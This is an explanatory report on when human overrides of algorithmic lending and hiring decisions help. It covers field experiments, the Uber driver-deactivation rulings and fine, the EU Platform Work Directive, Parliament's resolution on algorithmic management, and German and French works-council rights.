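A 2018 lending experiment, reported in *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), had the opposite result. The researchers worked with Credit2B, a company that scores business customers for suppliers who let them pay later. A neural network gave each customer a score and recommended a credit limit. The researchers randomly gave half of 428 lenders an on-screen slider to raise or lower the limit to reflect their "expertise and private information".

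Lenders without the slider could still depart from the model. Before the experiment, lending already differed from the recommended limit by 62% on average. But many employers required a Credit2B report before approving credit, and the slider made departures easier by changing the figure in the report itself. The experiment therefore compared lenders who had more discretion with lenders who had less, rather than comparing human decisions with the model's.

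Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the model by 18% more than the others did. They made many small cuts and a few large increases, but didn't lend more overall. Over the next two months, their late-payment rate fell by 13% more than the other group's.

Nearly all of that gain came from private firms with no social media account, about which there was little public information. For listed companies, and for private firms that were on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter, extra discretion made no detectable difference. Where several suppliers competed for the same customer, it made payment worse. But orders grew much faster among lenders with the slider, so they may have knowingly accepted some late payers in return for sales. The supplier might not consider that a mistake, even though it would count as one in a model trained only to predict late payment.

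Two months is a short time, and the borrowers were businesses. The researchers did not register in advance which groups of customers they would compare, although they chose the groups based on earlier theory. Costello sat on the scoring company's advisory board.

### Loan officers with the last word

More recent evidence on lending to individuals is less favourable to human underwriters. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report a randomised experiment at a large car-loan company. Loans underwritten by an algorithm earned 10.2% more profit and had 6.8% fewer defaults than those that went through the human process. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on riskier and more complex ones.

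That is awkward for banks that automate the easy cases and send the difficult ones to staff. German banks commonly do this, according to HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an interview-based case study. Software, usually following fixed if-then rules, rates each application green (approved), red (refused) or yellow (decided by a risk analyst). Front-desk staff, who talk to the customer, have no authority over the green and red cases.

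One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave whom the adviser would never have thought the bank could offer a mortgage, until a caseworker said to process the application manually. The exception was sensible, but it depended on asking the right colleague. Some staff didn't know whether their system used fixed rules or AI, or what its limits were. HIIG considers human expertise indispensable in such cases. The interviews make that plausible for the parents, but the case study does not measure how manually approved loans turned out.

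A Chinese lender to small businesses let AI decide every application from 2021, then brought loan officers back in mid-2023. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer make up for risky borrowers by charging them more. It also wanted customers whom data alone described poorly. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A loan officer then meets the applicant online for about 30 minutes and decides.

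Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024:

| Average per loan | AI's recommendation | Officer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | ¥126,947 | ¥161,846 |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Length of credit line | 17 months | 25 months |
| Profit | ¥12,109 | ¥13,153 |

The officers raised profit by about 9% before deducting their own pay, but their credit limits were 27% larger. Their changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans. The profit under the AI's terms is an estimate, because nobody took out those loans. It assumes a borrower would have been just as likely to default on the smaller, more expensive loan the AI proposed. The average gain is small enough that different assumptions might matter, though the researchers tried several and reached the same conclusions about which officers' decisions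 helped.

### When AI conducts the interview

How good an override is depends on what the person knows, and AI can also supply that knowledge. In *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment company randomly assigned applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those given the choice, 78% picked the AI. The agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and told applicants that it was an AI. All applicants then took a written test, and in every group a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the test and made the final decision.

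The company's recruiters made offers to 9.73% of applicants interviewed by the AI and 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, an increase of 12%. They had expected the AI to do worse. Applicants interviewed by the AI were also 18% more likely to start work and 17% more likely to still be there a month later. If the extra offers had gone to weaker candidates, starts and retention would probably have risen by less than offers did. A newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026), also reports that the new employees were no less productive.

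In the transcripts, the AI covered slightly more of the required topics and drew out more of what recruiters look for, which may explain the result. Recruiters also gave less weight to the interview score and more to the language test when the AI led the interview.

But the experiment changed two things at once, because recruiters had conducted the human-led interviews they reviewed but not the AI-led ones. Judging an interview from a record might improve decisions even if a human colleague had asked the questions. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters also needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI recruitment, cautions that the results come from one provider, one labour market and one kind of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at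 the company after the study ended.

A smaller experiment, reported in *Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025), varied only what recruiters could read about the same applicants. The 1,108 applicants, all for technical jobs, completed an AI interview. Some recruiters saw a CV and an automated CV score, while others also saw the AI's report on the interview. Hiring managers then interviewed the shortlisted candidates without knowing which recruiter had picked whom. They passed 46% of those picked with the report and 29% of those picked without it.

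The recruiters who had the report chose people with weaker CV scores, so they departed from one algorithm because of new information from another. The difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 34 percentage points, and passing an interview isn't the same as doing the job well. Two of the researchers work for the company that sells the interview.

### Why overriding helped some firms and hurt others

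Whether an override helped seems to depend mostly on whether the person knew something the algorithm didn't. A supplier who has dealt with a small private firm for years may know that it pays late every August but always catches up. A hiring manager who has read a CV and talked with the applicant for half an hour about data entry probably has little to add to a test built on thousands of past employees.

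This also helps to reconcile the lending studies. Software combines the many figures in a complex file better than people do, but when a file is thin, a person can go and find out more. Banks that send every borderline score to an officer treat both kinds of file the same way. They might do better to send the thin files to officers and leave the complex ones to the model.

None of these studies covered promotion, where managers have already watched the candidates work. Hoffman and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange which found that managers' discretion in assessing performance can be valuable in a skilled profession. This is some reason to expect better overrides in promotion than in call-centre hiring, as long as the managers want the best candidate to win.

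At the Chinese lender, Chen and colleagues found that officers added more profit when their notes mentioned details such as support from the borrower's family or the explanation for an old lawsuit. Officers added less when they came from the borrower's home town or had approved fewer loans than their colleagues. These two factors were linked to larger changes in profit than any of the useful notes were. In car lending, *Rise of the Machines* reports that people did worst, compared with the algorithm, around thresholds where their own interests were most likely to conflict with the lender's. Officers can also get round a model without overriding it, by manipulating the facts they enter so that an application passes. Slides for *Rise of the Machines* cite earlier research on their incentives to do this.

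In July 2024 the Chinese company began to judge loan officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the quantity. After that, the officers' local knowledge helped more, and ties and targets did less harm, but tiredness and distrust of the AI did more harm than before.

Results also depend on which recommendations people override. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators assessed loan applications with an algorithm's help. Only some evaluators saw the reasons behind its recommendations. People and the algorithm together performed better than either alone. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that the gain came from a fairly small number of well-chosen corrections, and that evaluators made decisions worse when they disagreed with the algorithm too often.

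Showing evaluators the algorithm's reasons barely changed how often they disagreed with it, but helped them disagree when it was wrong. Conflicting reasons were a useful warning sign, for instance when the algorithm recommended a refusal but listed mostly favourable facts.

Evaluators have to look for such signs, and they are less likely to do so when the algorithm is good. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, had 181 professional recruiters review 44 CVs with AI help of varying quality, and found that those with the better AI paid less attention. A firm that improves its software may therefore get less from its reviewers, both because there are fewer errors to catch and because the reviewers pay less attention.

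Feedback might keep people alert. A supplier learns within weeks whether a customer has paid, but the managers in the job-test study generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to notice that the people they hired as exceptions kept leaving. Even so, the benefits of the test seemed to grow over time, which suggests that managers slowly learned to use it. An employer could speed this up by sending each manager a yearly list of their exceptions and how long those people stayed.

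### What happened to the people they rejected

A list of how a manager's overrides turned out would cover only one of the two kinds of override. The bank later learns whether a loan officer was right to approve someone the score would refuse, but it never learns whether she was right to refuse someone the score would approve, because there is no loan to track.

Even the outcomes a bank can observe can mislead it. Suppose an officer approves 50 out of 500 low-scoring applicants and 45 of them repay. On the figures used earlier, the bank makes €2,500, so her overrides were worthwhile. But the bank can't conclude that 90% of the other 450 would also have repaid, since she presumably chose the safest. If she also turned away 50 high scorers, the bank can't tell from its records whether she prevented some defaults or rejected people who would have repaid. The Chinese lender's records contain even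 less, because privacy rules forbid it to keep any information about rejected applicants.

Random assignment solves part of the problem. When the lenders who get a slider, or the applicants who meet an AI interviewer, are chosen at random, researchers can compare whole groups without knowing how each rejected person would have done. They learn whether more discretion helped on average, but not which refusals were mistakes.

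Researchers can also track what happens to rejected applicants. In *A Brave New World of Hiring* (2026), Avery, Ip and colleagues had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same interviews for technology jobs in the United States, then looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. Recruiters' scores drifted over the day, and their opinion of the first answer affected how they judged the rest.

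Finding work somewhere is a reasonable sign of ability, but other employers' choices are not independent of the tool. Most of the hundred largest American companies use it, so a high score might predict finding work partly because the next firm used the same software to score the applicant.

A bank could test its cut-off directly by lending to a random sample of people it would normally refuse. On the scorecard described earlier, applicants just below the cut-off of 180 have odds of repaying of about four to one, so out of 100 such borrowers, about 80 would repay and 20 would default. The bank would lose about €40,000. A large bank could afford this, but the test would also leave 20 people with debts they can't repay.

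Employers will be more reluctant to hire at random. *AI Integration in Hiring*, a trial listed in the AEA RCT Registry that runs until December 2027, randomly varies whether AI screens CVs before recruiters make the final review, then measures how employees perform. It will observe only the people who got the job. A cheaper check is to add a few randomly chosen rejects to the interview list without telling the interviewers which ones they are. If those candidates pass about as often as the shortlisted ones, neither the software nor the recruiter has been doing much to pick better candidates.

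## Platform work in the EU and the plan to cover all employees

The lenders and employers in those studies let researchers examine the results of their overrides, but drivers whose accounts Uber had blocked had to go to court to learn how it had judged them. Uber and its rival Ola use algorithms to match drivers with passengers, calculate fares and look for fraud. A driver who loses access to the app loses the income from it the same day. The EU has since passed a directive for people who work through such platforms, and the European Parliament wants similar rules for every employee.

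### Two employees who had to agree

A group of drivers sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam with the help of a British union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU). The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023. In one of them, according to WageIndicator's case summary *April 2023*, Uber had notified drivers without any personal contact that it was deactivating their accounts, accusing them of fraud. The other two cases were mostly about how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and about scores such as Ola's "fraud probability score".

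The drivers relied on the GDPR right to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. The judges held that this right covers only decisions that are solely automated, as described in Article 22. Uber therefore owed the drivers an explanation of the deactivations only if no person had really influenced the result.

Uber said that people had decided to deactivate the accounts. Its software flagged possible fraud, and a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own experience. Two team members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. According to the Dutch law firm De Clercq, the lower court had accepted this explanation and found the human involvement meaningful.

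The Court of Appeal held that the decisions were solely automated because the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a set of London barristers. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown that the two employees made a real difference to the outcome.

On paper, Uber's procedure was better than most of those described so far, because two people had to agree on a decision. But often only the driver can explain a suspicious pattern. If software flags him for cancelling twelve trips in a week, he may know that the passengers asked him to, and two employees looking at the trip data won't find that out unless they ask. Uber could have strengthened its case with records of what the team looked at and how often it cleared a driver the software had flagged.

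### An explanation only for those without a reviewer

Metikoš (2023) explains in the Dutch legal commentary *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information but refused one driver's. Uber and Ola had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their relative weight at an aggregate level, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons. The companies objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the judges replied that secrecy could not justify withholding everything, because the companies could give a partial account and still protect their methods.

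In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply in the case of two drivers and ordered it to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Faragher, 2023, *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers*).

Metikoš welcomes the explanation the court required but criticises its narrow reading of the right. Under that reading, nobody has to explain the algorithm's part in the many decisions where it does most of the assessment but a person has the final say. Austria's data protection authority read the right more broadly in 2020, when it upheld a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

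The narrow reading would also let a company stop explaining its software's scores because it had improved its human review, which it should not be able to do. If Uber had told its team to telephone every flagged driver and weigh the answer, drivers would have received fairer decisions, but those still deactivated would have lost this right to learn how the software had scored them.

### The €825 million fine

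A French human rights association, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, had meanwhile complained to France's data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber's main European establishment is in Amsterdam. In August 2026 it fined Uber €824,990,000. It found that Uber had made automated decisions with no human intervention, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The decisions dated from 2018 to 2022 (PPC Land, 2026), so the fine came more than three and a half years after the conduct ended.

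The CNIL lists temporary but not permanent deactivations for suspected fraud, and both kinds for low customer ratings. A company that never involves a person is easier to catch than one that employs two reviewers, because a court then has to assess the reviewers' influence.

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that a spokesperson told Reuters the company's policies include human reviews.

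### What the Platform Work Directive requires

The Platform Work Directive (Directive 2024/2831) regulates algorithmic management in Articles 7 to 15. These articles cover both systems that take decisions and systems that only support them, so they largely avoid the question of whether a decision was solely automated. Most of them protect self-employed drivers and couriers as well as employees.

Article 7 bans platforms from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, to collect data while the person isn't working or offering to work, or to predict whether workers will join a union. These bans apply from the start of recruitment.

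Under Articles 8 and 9, when a platform assesses the risks its systems pose to personal data, it must ask workers and their representatives for their views and give the representatives the assessment. It must also tell workers which data and main factors its systems use, how much each matters, and on what grounds it may suspend an account or refuse payment. Representatives receive more detailed information about all the relevant systems.

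Under Article 10, a person must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. This includes temporary suspensions, so a platform that wants to block a driver at two in the morning after a passenger reports an assault needs someone on duty. That costs money, and the block might be dangerously delayed if the night shift is too small.

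The same article requires the platform to employ enough people to oversee its systems. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, including the authority to override automated decisions. The platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for doing this work. Such a rule would have helped Polish job-centre clerks, who feared their supervisors.

But the protection applies to the people in charge of oversight. The paragraph on suspensions and terminations requires only that "a human being" decide, and does not repeat the conditions on training and authority. A platform might argue that an employee who approves fifty deactivations an hour meets this requirement. The Amsterdam ruling suggests that judges may require more, but it interpreted the GDPR, so a court would have to reach the same conclusion separately under the directive.

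At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate how decisions taken or supported by its systems affect workers. It must involve the workers' representatives in the evaluation and give them the results. If it finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, it must take the necessary steps, which may mean changing the system or stopping its use.

Article 11 lets a worker ask for an explanation of any decision the system took or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. The platform must give written reasons for a suspension, a refusal to pay or a similarly serious decision no later than the day it takes effect. The worker, or a representative acting for them, can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to send a precise written reply. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct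 it or, where that is impossible, compensate the worker. For comparison, two of the Amsterdam drivers were still waiting for a proper explanation six months after winning on appeal.

Article 12 requires platforms to assess the risks, including stress, that their systems pose to employees' safety and health, and bans systems that put undue pressure on employees.

Under Articles 13 to 15, a platform must inform and consult workers' representatives before it introduces an automated system or substantially changes how it uses one. The representatives may bring in an expert of their choice when they need one to form an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, as long as the cost is proportionate. With the information that Article 9 guarantees, such an expert could start earlier and know more than the engineers whom the teachers' union Gilda hired in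 Italy.

The platform still makes the decision after hearing the representatives' opinion. Where employees have no representatives, it only has to inform the employees directly. The representatives of self-employed workers can see the assessments and request reviews of individual decisions, but they have no right to be consulted before a platform introduces a new system. A courier's employment status therefore affects how much influence his representatives have over the software. The directive also tries to make it easier for workers to establish that they are employees.

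### Four countries out of 27

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted three: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. The fourth is probably Lithuania, since the news site 444 filed its report, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), under those three countries and Lithuania.

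About half of the other countries were debating bills. France was still drafting one, and the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, had only recently asked the federal government to produce a draft. The European Commission urged the latecomers to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

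The delay matters because a directive generally binds private companies only through national law. Simet and Bacciarelli use a figure of about 43 million people working through apps in the EU, and most of them cannot yet rely on the rules in Article 10. A driver in Berlin can still use the GDPR, but he would have to argue about whether a person really reviewed his case.

*Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) describes food couriers in Germany who work for a subcontractor, not for the platform whose app gives them their orders. Their boss may know them and be able to vouch for them, but have no access to the system that blocked them. The directive requires member states to give these couriers the same protection as people who work directly for the platform. Bronowicka and Kocher would go further and prohibit subcontracted labour in the sector, as the Bundesrat has suggested.

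### Parliament's list of decisions for humans

Algorithmic management started on platforms but has spread well beyond them. A computer program monitors the performance of 26.5% of workers in the EU, and 27.4% receive their tasks through a computer system, according to the European Parliament's resolution *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). Parliament adopted the resolution on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, objecting that the directive leaves workers outside platforms less protected. Parliament can't propose EU laws itself, so it asks the Commission to propose one and sets out what the law should contain.

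The law would apply to every worker and employer. Under Recommendation 6, a human would always decide whether to start or end employment, renew a contract, change pay, or take disciplinary action. These decisions would also be subject to human review.

This list is longer than the directive's, and much longer than that of California's SB 947, which covers only discipline and dismissal. It is also vague about hiring. If "initiation of employment" includes every refusal, a person would have to make the 950 rejections that software made in the example of 1,000 applicants. If it means only the choice of whom to employ, the recruiter who picks five people from the remaining 50 already meets the requirement. The resolution says that candidates should receive information about the systems when they apply, but it gives "workers" the right to ask for a review, and most applicants are not workers.

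The rule on pay could apply to a very large number of decisions. Suppose a warehouse company uses software to calculate a monthly bonus for 5,000 employees. If each bonus counts as a change in pay and a manager spends two minutes on it, the work takes 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. The company would be tempted to have someone approve the whole list at once. Having a person approve the formula, check a sample and look at the unusual cases would be more useful, but it is not clear that this is what the recommendation requires.

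### Promotion is missing from the list

Recommendation 6 does not list promotion among the decisions that a human must make, perhaps unintentionally. The resolution takes its definition of algorithmic management from the Platform Work Directive, whose rules on automated systems explicitly cover promotion. The general duty of human oversight would therefore apply to software that ranks employees for promotion, even though the specific duty to have a person decide might not.

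The rule on pay would cover a promotion only for the employee who gets the job, because a promotion normally brings that person a raise. If software ranked 40 people for one post, a manager would have to decide on the winner's higher salary, but could approve the top name without reading about the other 39, whose pay would stay the same. An employee who was passed over might still obtain an explanation, because the resolution would require one for decisions that affect essential aspects of employment, including performance evaluation. She could then request a review if she believed the decision had infringed her rights, though being the better candidate would not necessarily be sufficient grounds.

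### Who would hold the power to override

The employer would designate the people with authority to override and would have to tell staff who they are. As under the directive, these people would need competence and training. But the resolution does not repeat the directive's rule protecting them from dismissal. It protects "workers exercising their rights", which may not cover a manager who overrules the company's software as part of the job. Another recommendation says the new law must protect people at least as well as the directive does. That might fill the gap, but stating the protection explicitly would be safer.

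Staff representatives could not override a system's decisions, but they could ask the employer to review how the system works if they had a "justified concern" about bias, faults or a threat to workers' health. Such requests suit repeated errors, since representatives can collect cases from many employees, as the Houston teachers' union did. But the employer would conduct the review, and the recommendation sets no deadline, does not suspend the system in the meantime, and does not establish who judges whether a concern is justified.

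| | Platform Work Directive | Parliament's resolution |
|---|---|---|
| People covered | those who work through platforms | all workers |
| Decisions a human must make | restricting, suspending or ending an account or contract, and equally harmful decisions | hiring, dismissal, renewal, pay and discipline |
| Power to override | trained overseers at the platform | people the employer designates |
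| Explicit protection for those overseers | yes | no |
| Representatives' say over the system | consultation, and a part in evaluations every two years | consultation, and a right to request a review |
| Paid expert for representatives | yes, on larger platforms | expert help is a topic for consultation |
| Legal force | binding on member states | none until the EU passes a law |

Employers would also have to consult representatives before introducing or updating systems that directly affect pay, evaluation, working arrangements, task allocation or working time. Hiring is not on that list, so an employer might buy CV-screening software without consulting anyone. Under the existing EU consultation law that the recommendation builds on, the two sides should try to agree on such changes, but the employer can go ahead without an agreement. Works councils in Germany have stronger rights under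 national law.

### The Commission's reply and the Quality Jobs Act

In its March 2026 reply, the Commission welcomed the resolution's aims and repeated its general commitment to answer such requests with a legislative act, but said this would depend on the outcome of its talks with employers and unions. It wanted to focus on enforcing and clarifying the existing rules, and to consider "targeted complementary measures" only where necessary. A parliamentary source called the reply "real doublespeak", according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026).

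By then the Commission was already consulting on a broader Quality Jobs Act, which its president, Ursula von der Leyen, had announced in 2025. In the first round, 12 trade unions and 22 employers' organisations gave their views. A second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). It covered algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement. Unions and employers could have chosen to negotiate their own agreement on these matters.

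BusinessEurope, the main European employers' association, thinks that jobs in Europe are generally good and warns that excessive regulation could harm competitiveness, according to Pape's parliamentary briefing *Towards a quality jobs act*. This position concerns job quality in general, so it is unclear whether BusinessEurope would accept a specific rule such as a requirement that a human decide on dismissals, which is probably already the practice at many employers.

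The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) wants the EU to regulate algorithmic management on the principle of "human in control". European unions set out more detailed demands in 2023. The Romanian confederation BNS asked the Commission to stop algorithms from deciding on dismissals or pay cuts, according to *BNS vrea limite pentru AI la serviciu* (Dumbraveanu, 2026). Algorithmic management is not every union's priority, though. When 800 workers from construction, transport, hospitality and the food industry rallied in Brussels on 1 December, the main demands reported by the building workers' federation EFBWW concerned subcontracting, labour agencies and inspections.

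In *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, labour-law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) make the fullest case for giving staff representatives more than a right to be consulted. They want the act to guarantee an independent human review and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. They also want unions to bargain over whether an employer introduces a system and how it is designed, because representatives who hear about it shortly before installation can't change much. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and kept the technology's productivity gains. Three firms are a small sample, but the result is some evidence against the worry that involving workers makes new technology useless.

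Another Commission proposal, the Digital Omnibus, could work against the act. Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded it would weaken the data protection rights of all workers. The Uber drivers used such rights to win in Amsterdam. An employee who can't obtain her data will find it hard to show that a human review was a formality.

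### What the leaked drafts contain

The Commission had not published the Quality Jobs Act by 9 December 2026. It had hoped to publish it early that month, but publication was now due on 15 December, according to *Draft EU law would ban AI brain monitoring at work* (Stanciuc, 2026). Journalists had seen leaked drafts, which the Commission could still change.

Those drafts would ban employers from using AI on workers' brain data to assess their cognitive abilities or monitor their mental activity. National governments could allow exceptions for specific purposes, such as detecting fatigue in dangerous jobs. The ban would affect few employees now, since hardly any employers record brain activity. By contrast, a computer program already monitors the performance of more than a quarter of workers.

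One draft also deals with algorithmic management more generally. Member states, in consultation with unions and employers' groups, would have to ensure that employers use it proportionately. If the final text went no further, each country would decide whether a person must make dismissal decisions. Consulting unions about national rules would also not give staff representatives at a particular company a say over the software it buys.

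Parliament and the national governments must agree on the text of any Commission proposal before it becomes law. The Platform Work Directive took almost three years to get from proposal to adoption, and countries then had two more years to apply it. At that pace, rules proposed in December 2026 would apply to employees from around the end of 2031, and later in any country that missed the deadline.

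## Works councils in Germany and France

Employees in Germany and France already have some of the influence over software that EU law may give others in the 2030s. In both countries, employers must tell an elected works council about certain systems before using them. German employers often also need the council's agreement. French employers usually need only its opinion, but French judges have repeatedly suspended AI tools when employers didn't wait for that opinion.

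### Where a German employer needs agreement

Section 87 of Germany's Works Constitution Act gives the works council co-determination over "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees", in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation. German courts read "designed to" broadly, so the section covers any system that could monitor employees, even if the employer bought it for another purpose.

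Most software that scores employees for promotion would fall under this rule, and software that scores other people might too. A bank's lending system scores borrowers, but if it records how often each loan officer overrides the score, the bank could also use it to monitor the officers. The council could insist that managers never penalize an officer for overrides. It could also oppose keeping the records at all, but then nobody could check whether the overrides were good decisions.

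Under section 95, the council must approve guidelines for selecting people for recruitment, transfer, regrading (a move to another pay grade) or dismissal, including guidelines drafted with AI. Section 94 also requires it to approve general criteria for assessing staff. A promotion normally involves a transfer or a higher grade, so a rule limiting the panel to the ten highest-scoring candidates would probably need the council's consent.

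Outside applicants can benefit too, because the council could make its consent depend on the random check of rejected files suggested earlier.

The Act names AI in three provisions but, as the law firm Freshfields points out, does not define it. Section 95 clearly covers selection criteria that a language model has written. It is less clear whether a model that ranks candidates without written criteria is itself a guideline, and an employer could argue that it has only a score, not a guideline. In establishments with more than 500 employees, the council can respond by requesting written guidelines, but in smaller ones the employer can choose to have none.

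A council that has to assess AI can call in an expert. Under section 80, the expert counts as necessary, so the employer can't argue that the council should manage without one. The employer pays, according to a toolkit from the CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources. But the two sides must still agree on the details, so they can still dispute the choice of expert and the fee.

### What happens when the council says no

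Suppose a company with 600 employees wants software to rank staff for promotion. The works council will agree only if the panel reads every candidate's file before it sees the scores, and the company refuses. Either side can take the dispute to a conciliation committee. The employer and the council appoint equal numbers of members and agree on an independent chair. If they can't agree on a chair, the labour court chooses one.

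Suppose each side appoints two members. They first vote without the chair and split two to two. After further discussion, the chair joins the vote and proposes a compromise: the company may rank its staff, but the panel must read the files first. The works council's two members support it, and it passes three to two. This award replaces the agreement the two sides failed to reach and binds the company. Either side has two weeks to challenge it in the labour court on the ground that the committee exceeded its powers.

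The council has no absolute veto, since the chair could also have sided with the company. It has bargaining power because the company may not use the system until there is an agreement or an award. The company also pays for the committee, including fees for the chair and any outside members. The delay and the expense give the company a reason to settle early.

A German works council can't call a strike over hiring or promotion software, because the Works Constitution Act forbids industrial action between councils and employers. It also can't interfere in management on its own initiative. It can help write the rules for promotion, but it can't order a manager to promote a particular employee.

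### Consent to a particular hire or promotion

Section 99 comes closer to giving the council power over individual decisions. A company that normally has more than 20 employees entitled to vote must ask for the council's consent before it recruits, transfers, grades or regrades anyone. It must also give the council the relevant documents and information about the people involved. The council has one week to refuse in writing, with reasons, and silence counts as consent.

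The council may refuse only on grounds listed in the Act. These include decisions that breach a selection guideline, a law or an agreement, or that harm other employees without good reason. The council can't refuse just because it thinks another candidate is better. But if the guideline requires the panel to read all 40 files and the panel read only ten, the council can refuse consent to the winner's promotion.

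If the council refuses consent, the employer can ask the labour court to replace it. In urgent cases, the employer can fill the post provisionally, but if the council disputes the urgency, the employer must go to court within three days. An employer that goes ahead without consent risks a court order to undo the appointment. The fine for disobeying that order is at most €250 a day, or about €91,000 a year, which a large company could easily afford.

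A successful refusal only blocks the person the employer chose. It doesn't give the job to the employee who was passed over, though the employer may have to repeat the selection. That employee has a separate right to discuss her performance and career prospects with the employer, and can bring a council member.

The council has less power over dismissals. The employer must consult it before dismissing someone, or the dismissal is void, but the employer can go ahead even if the council objects. California's SB 947, by contrast, requires a human check for some dismissals but none for promotions.

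### ChatGPT on private accounts

The Hamburg labour court considered the limits of section 87 on 16 January 2024. A medical technology manufacturer had let employees use ChatGPT and similar tools at work voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense, and had put guidelines on its intranet. According to the German lawyers Fingerle and Schubert (2024), the works council sought a temporary injunction to stop employees using the tools and make the company remove the guidelines.

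The court rejected the application, finding no right of co-determination over employees' conduct, monitoring or health protection, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Does permitting the use of AI in employment call the works council*. The law firm Bird & Bird explains that the judges saw no risk of surveillance because employees used the tools voluntarily and only through a web browser.

That reasoning wouldn't protect a company that bought its own ChatGPT accounts and could see who used them and for what. The case also didn't involve software that assesses staff. But it leaves councils with a practical problem. If a manager pastes ten appraisals into a private account and asks who deserves promotion, the company has no system for the council to inspect, and the council may never learn that AI was used.

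### Writing the human decision into an agreement

German law gives works councils a say over promotion software but doesn't require them to ask for a human final decision. Within the limits of the GDPR, a council could accept automatic rankings in return for better training, so employees' protection depends on the terms of its agreement with the employer.

An agreement between a German works council and an employer binds the employer directly, and employees can't give up their rights under it unless the council agrees. Either side can normally end it with three months' notice. But where a conciliation committee could impose a settlement, the old terms continue until a new agreement replaces them, so an employer that has promised to have a person read every promotion file must keep doing so even after cancelling the agreement.

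The CHRO Association advises companies to negotiate one master agreement on AI for the whole group or country, with an addendum for each system, and to set up a permanent joint committee with the works council. This way, a company doesn't have to restart negotiations for every tool. But a master agreement may promise a human final say without describing what the person must do.

An addendum on promotion software could be more precise. It might require the panel to read the files before it sees the scores, and the company to report every year how often panels departed from the ranking. It could also require new talks before the company adds data such as sick leave. A council could enforce terms like these much more easily than a general promise of human control.

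French unions have fewer agreements on digital tools and AI. The *Tableau de bord des leviers réglementaires et des outils juridiques*, a guide for representatives from the union confederation CFDT, notes that very few agreements cover these subjects. Employers have no legal duty to negotiate about AI as such, according to *L'IA au travail* (2024), a guide from the rival confederation CGT. But unions can raise it in compulsory negotiations on other subjects, such as jobs and career paths in companies with more than 300 employees.

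### France: an opinion before the decision

A French company with at least 50 employees must consult its works council before it introduces new technology. It must give the council precise written information and enough time to form an opinion, then explain how it responded. Consultation may delay a project by one month, or two if the council appoints an expert, according to *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq. The employer can then go ahead even if the council is opposed.

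The duty is weaker for recruitment. The employer must inform the council before using automated personnel management or methods that help select applicants, whereas the Labour Code requires consultation on techniques that monitor employees' work. CFDT lists CV-sorting software among the matters that require only information. A council could still argue for consultation on the ground that such software is a new technology, a term judges have recently read broadly.

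The council can appoint an expert to study a new technology. Under the Labour Code, the employer normally pays 80% of the fee for this kind of study and the council pays 20%, so the council would owe €6,000 for a €30,000 report. CFDT cites the article that sets this split, but tells representatives that the council must pay the whole fee from its own budget. The council would pay nothing if it raised AI during the regular consultation on social policy, when the employer pays the expert in full.

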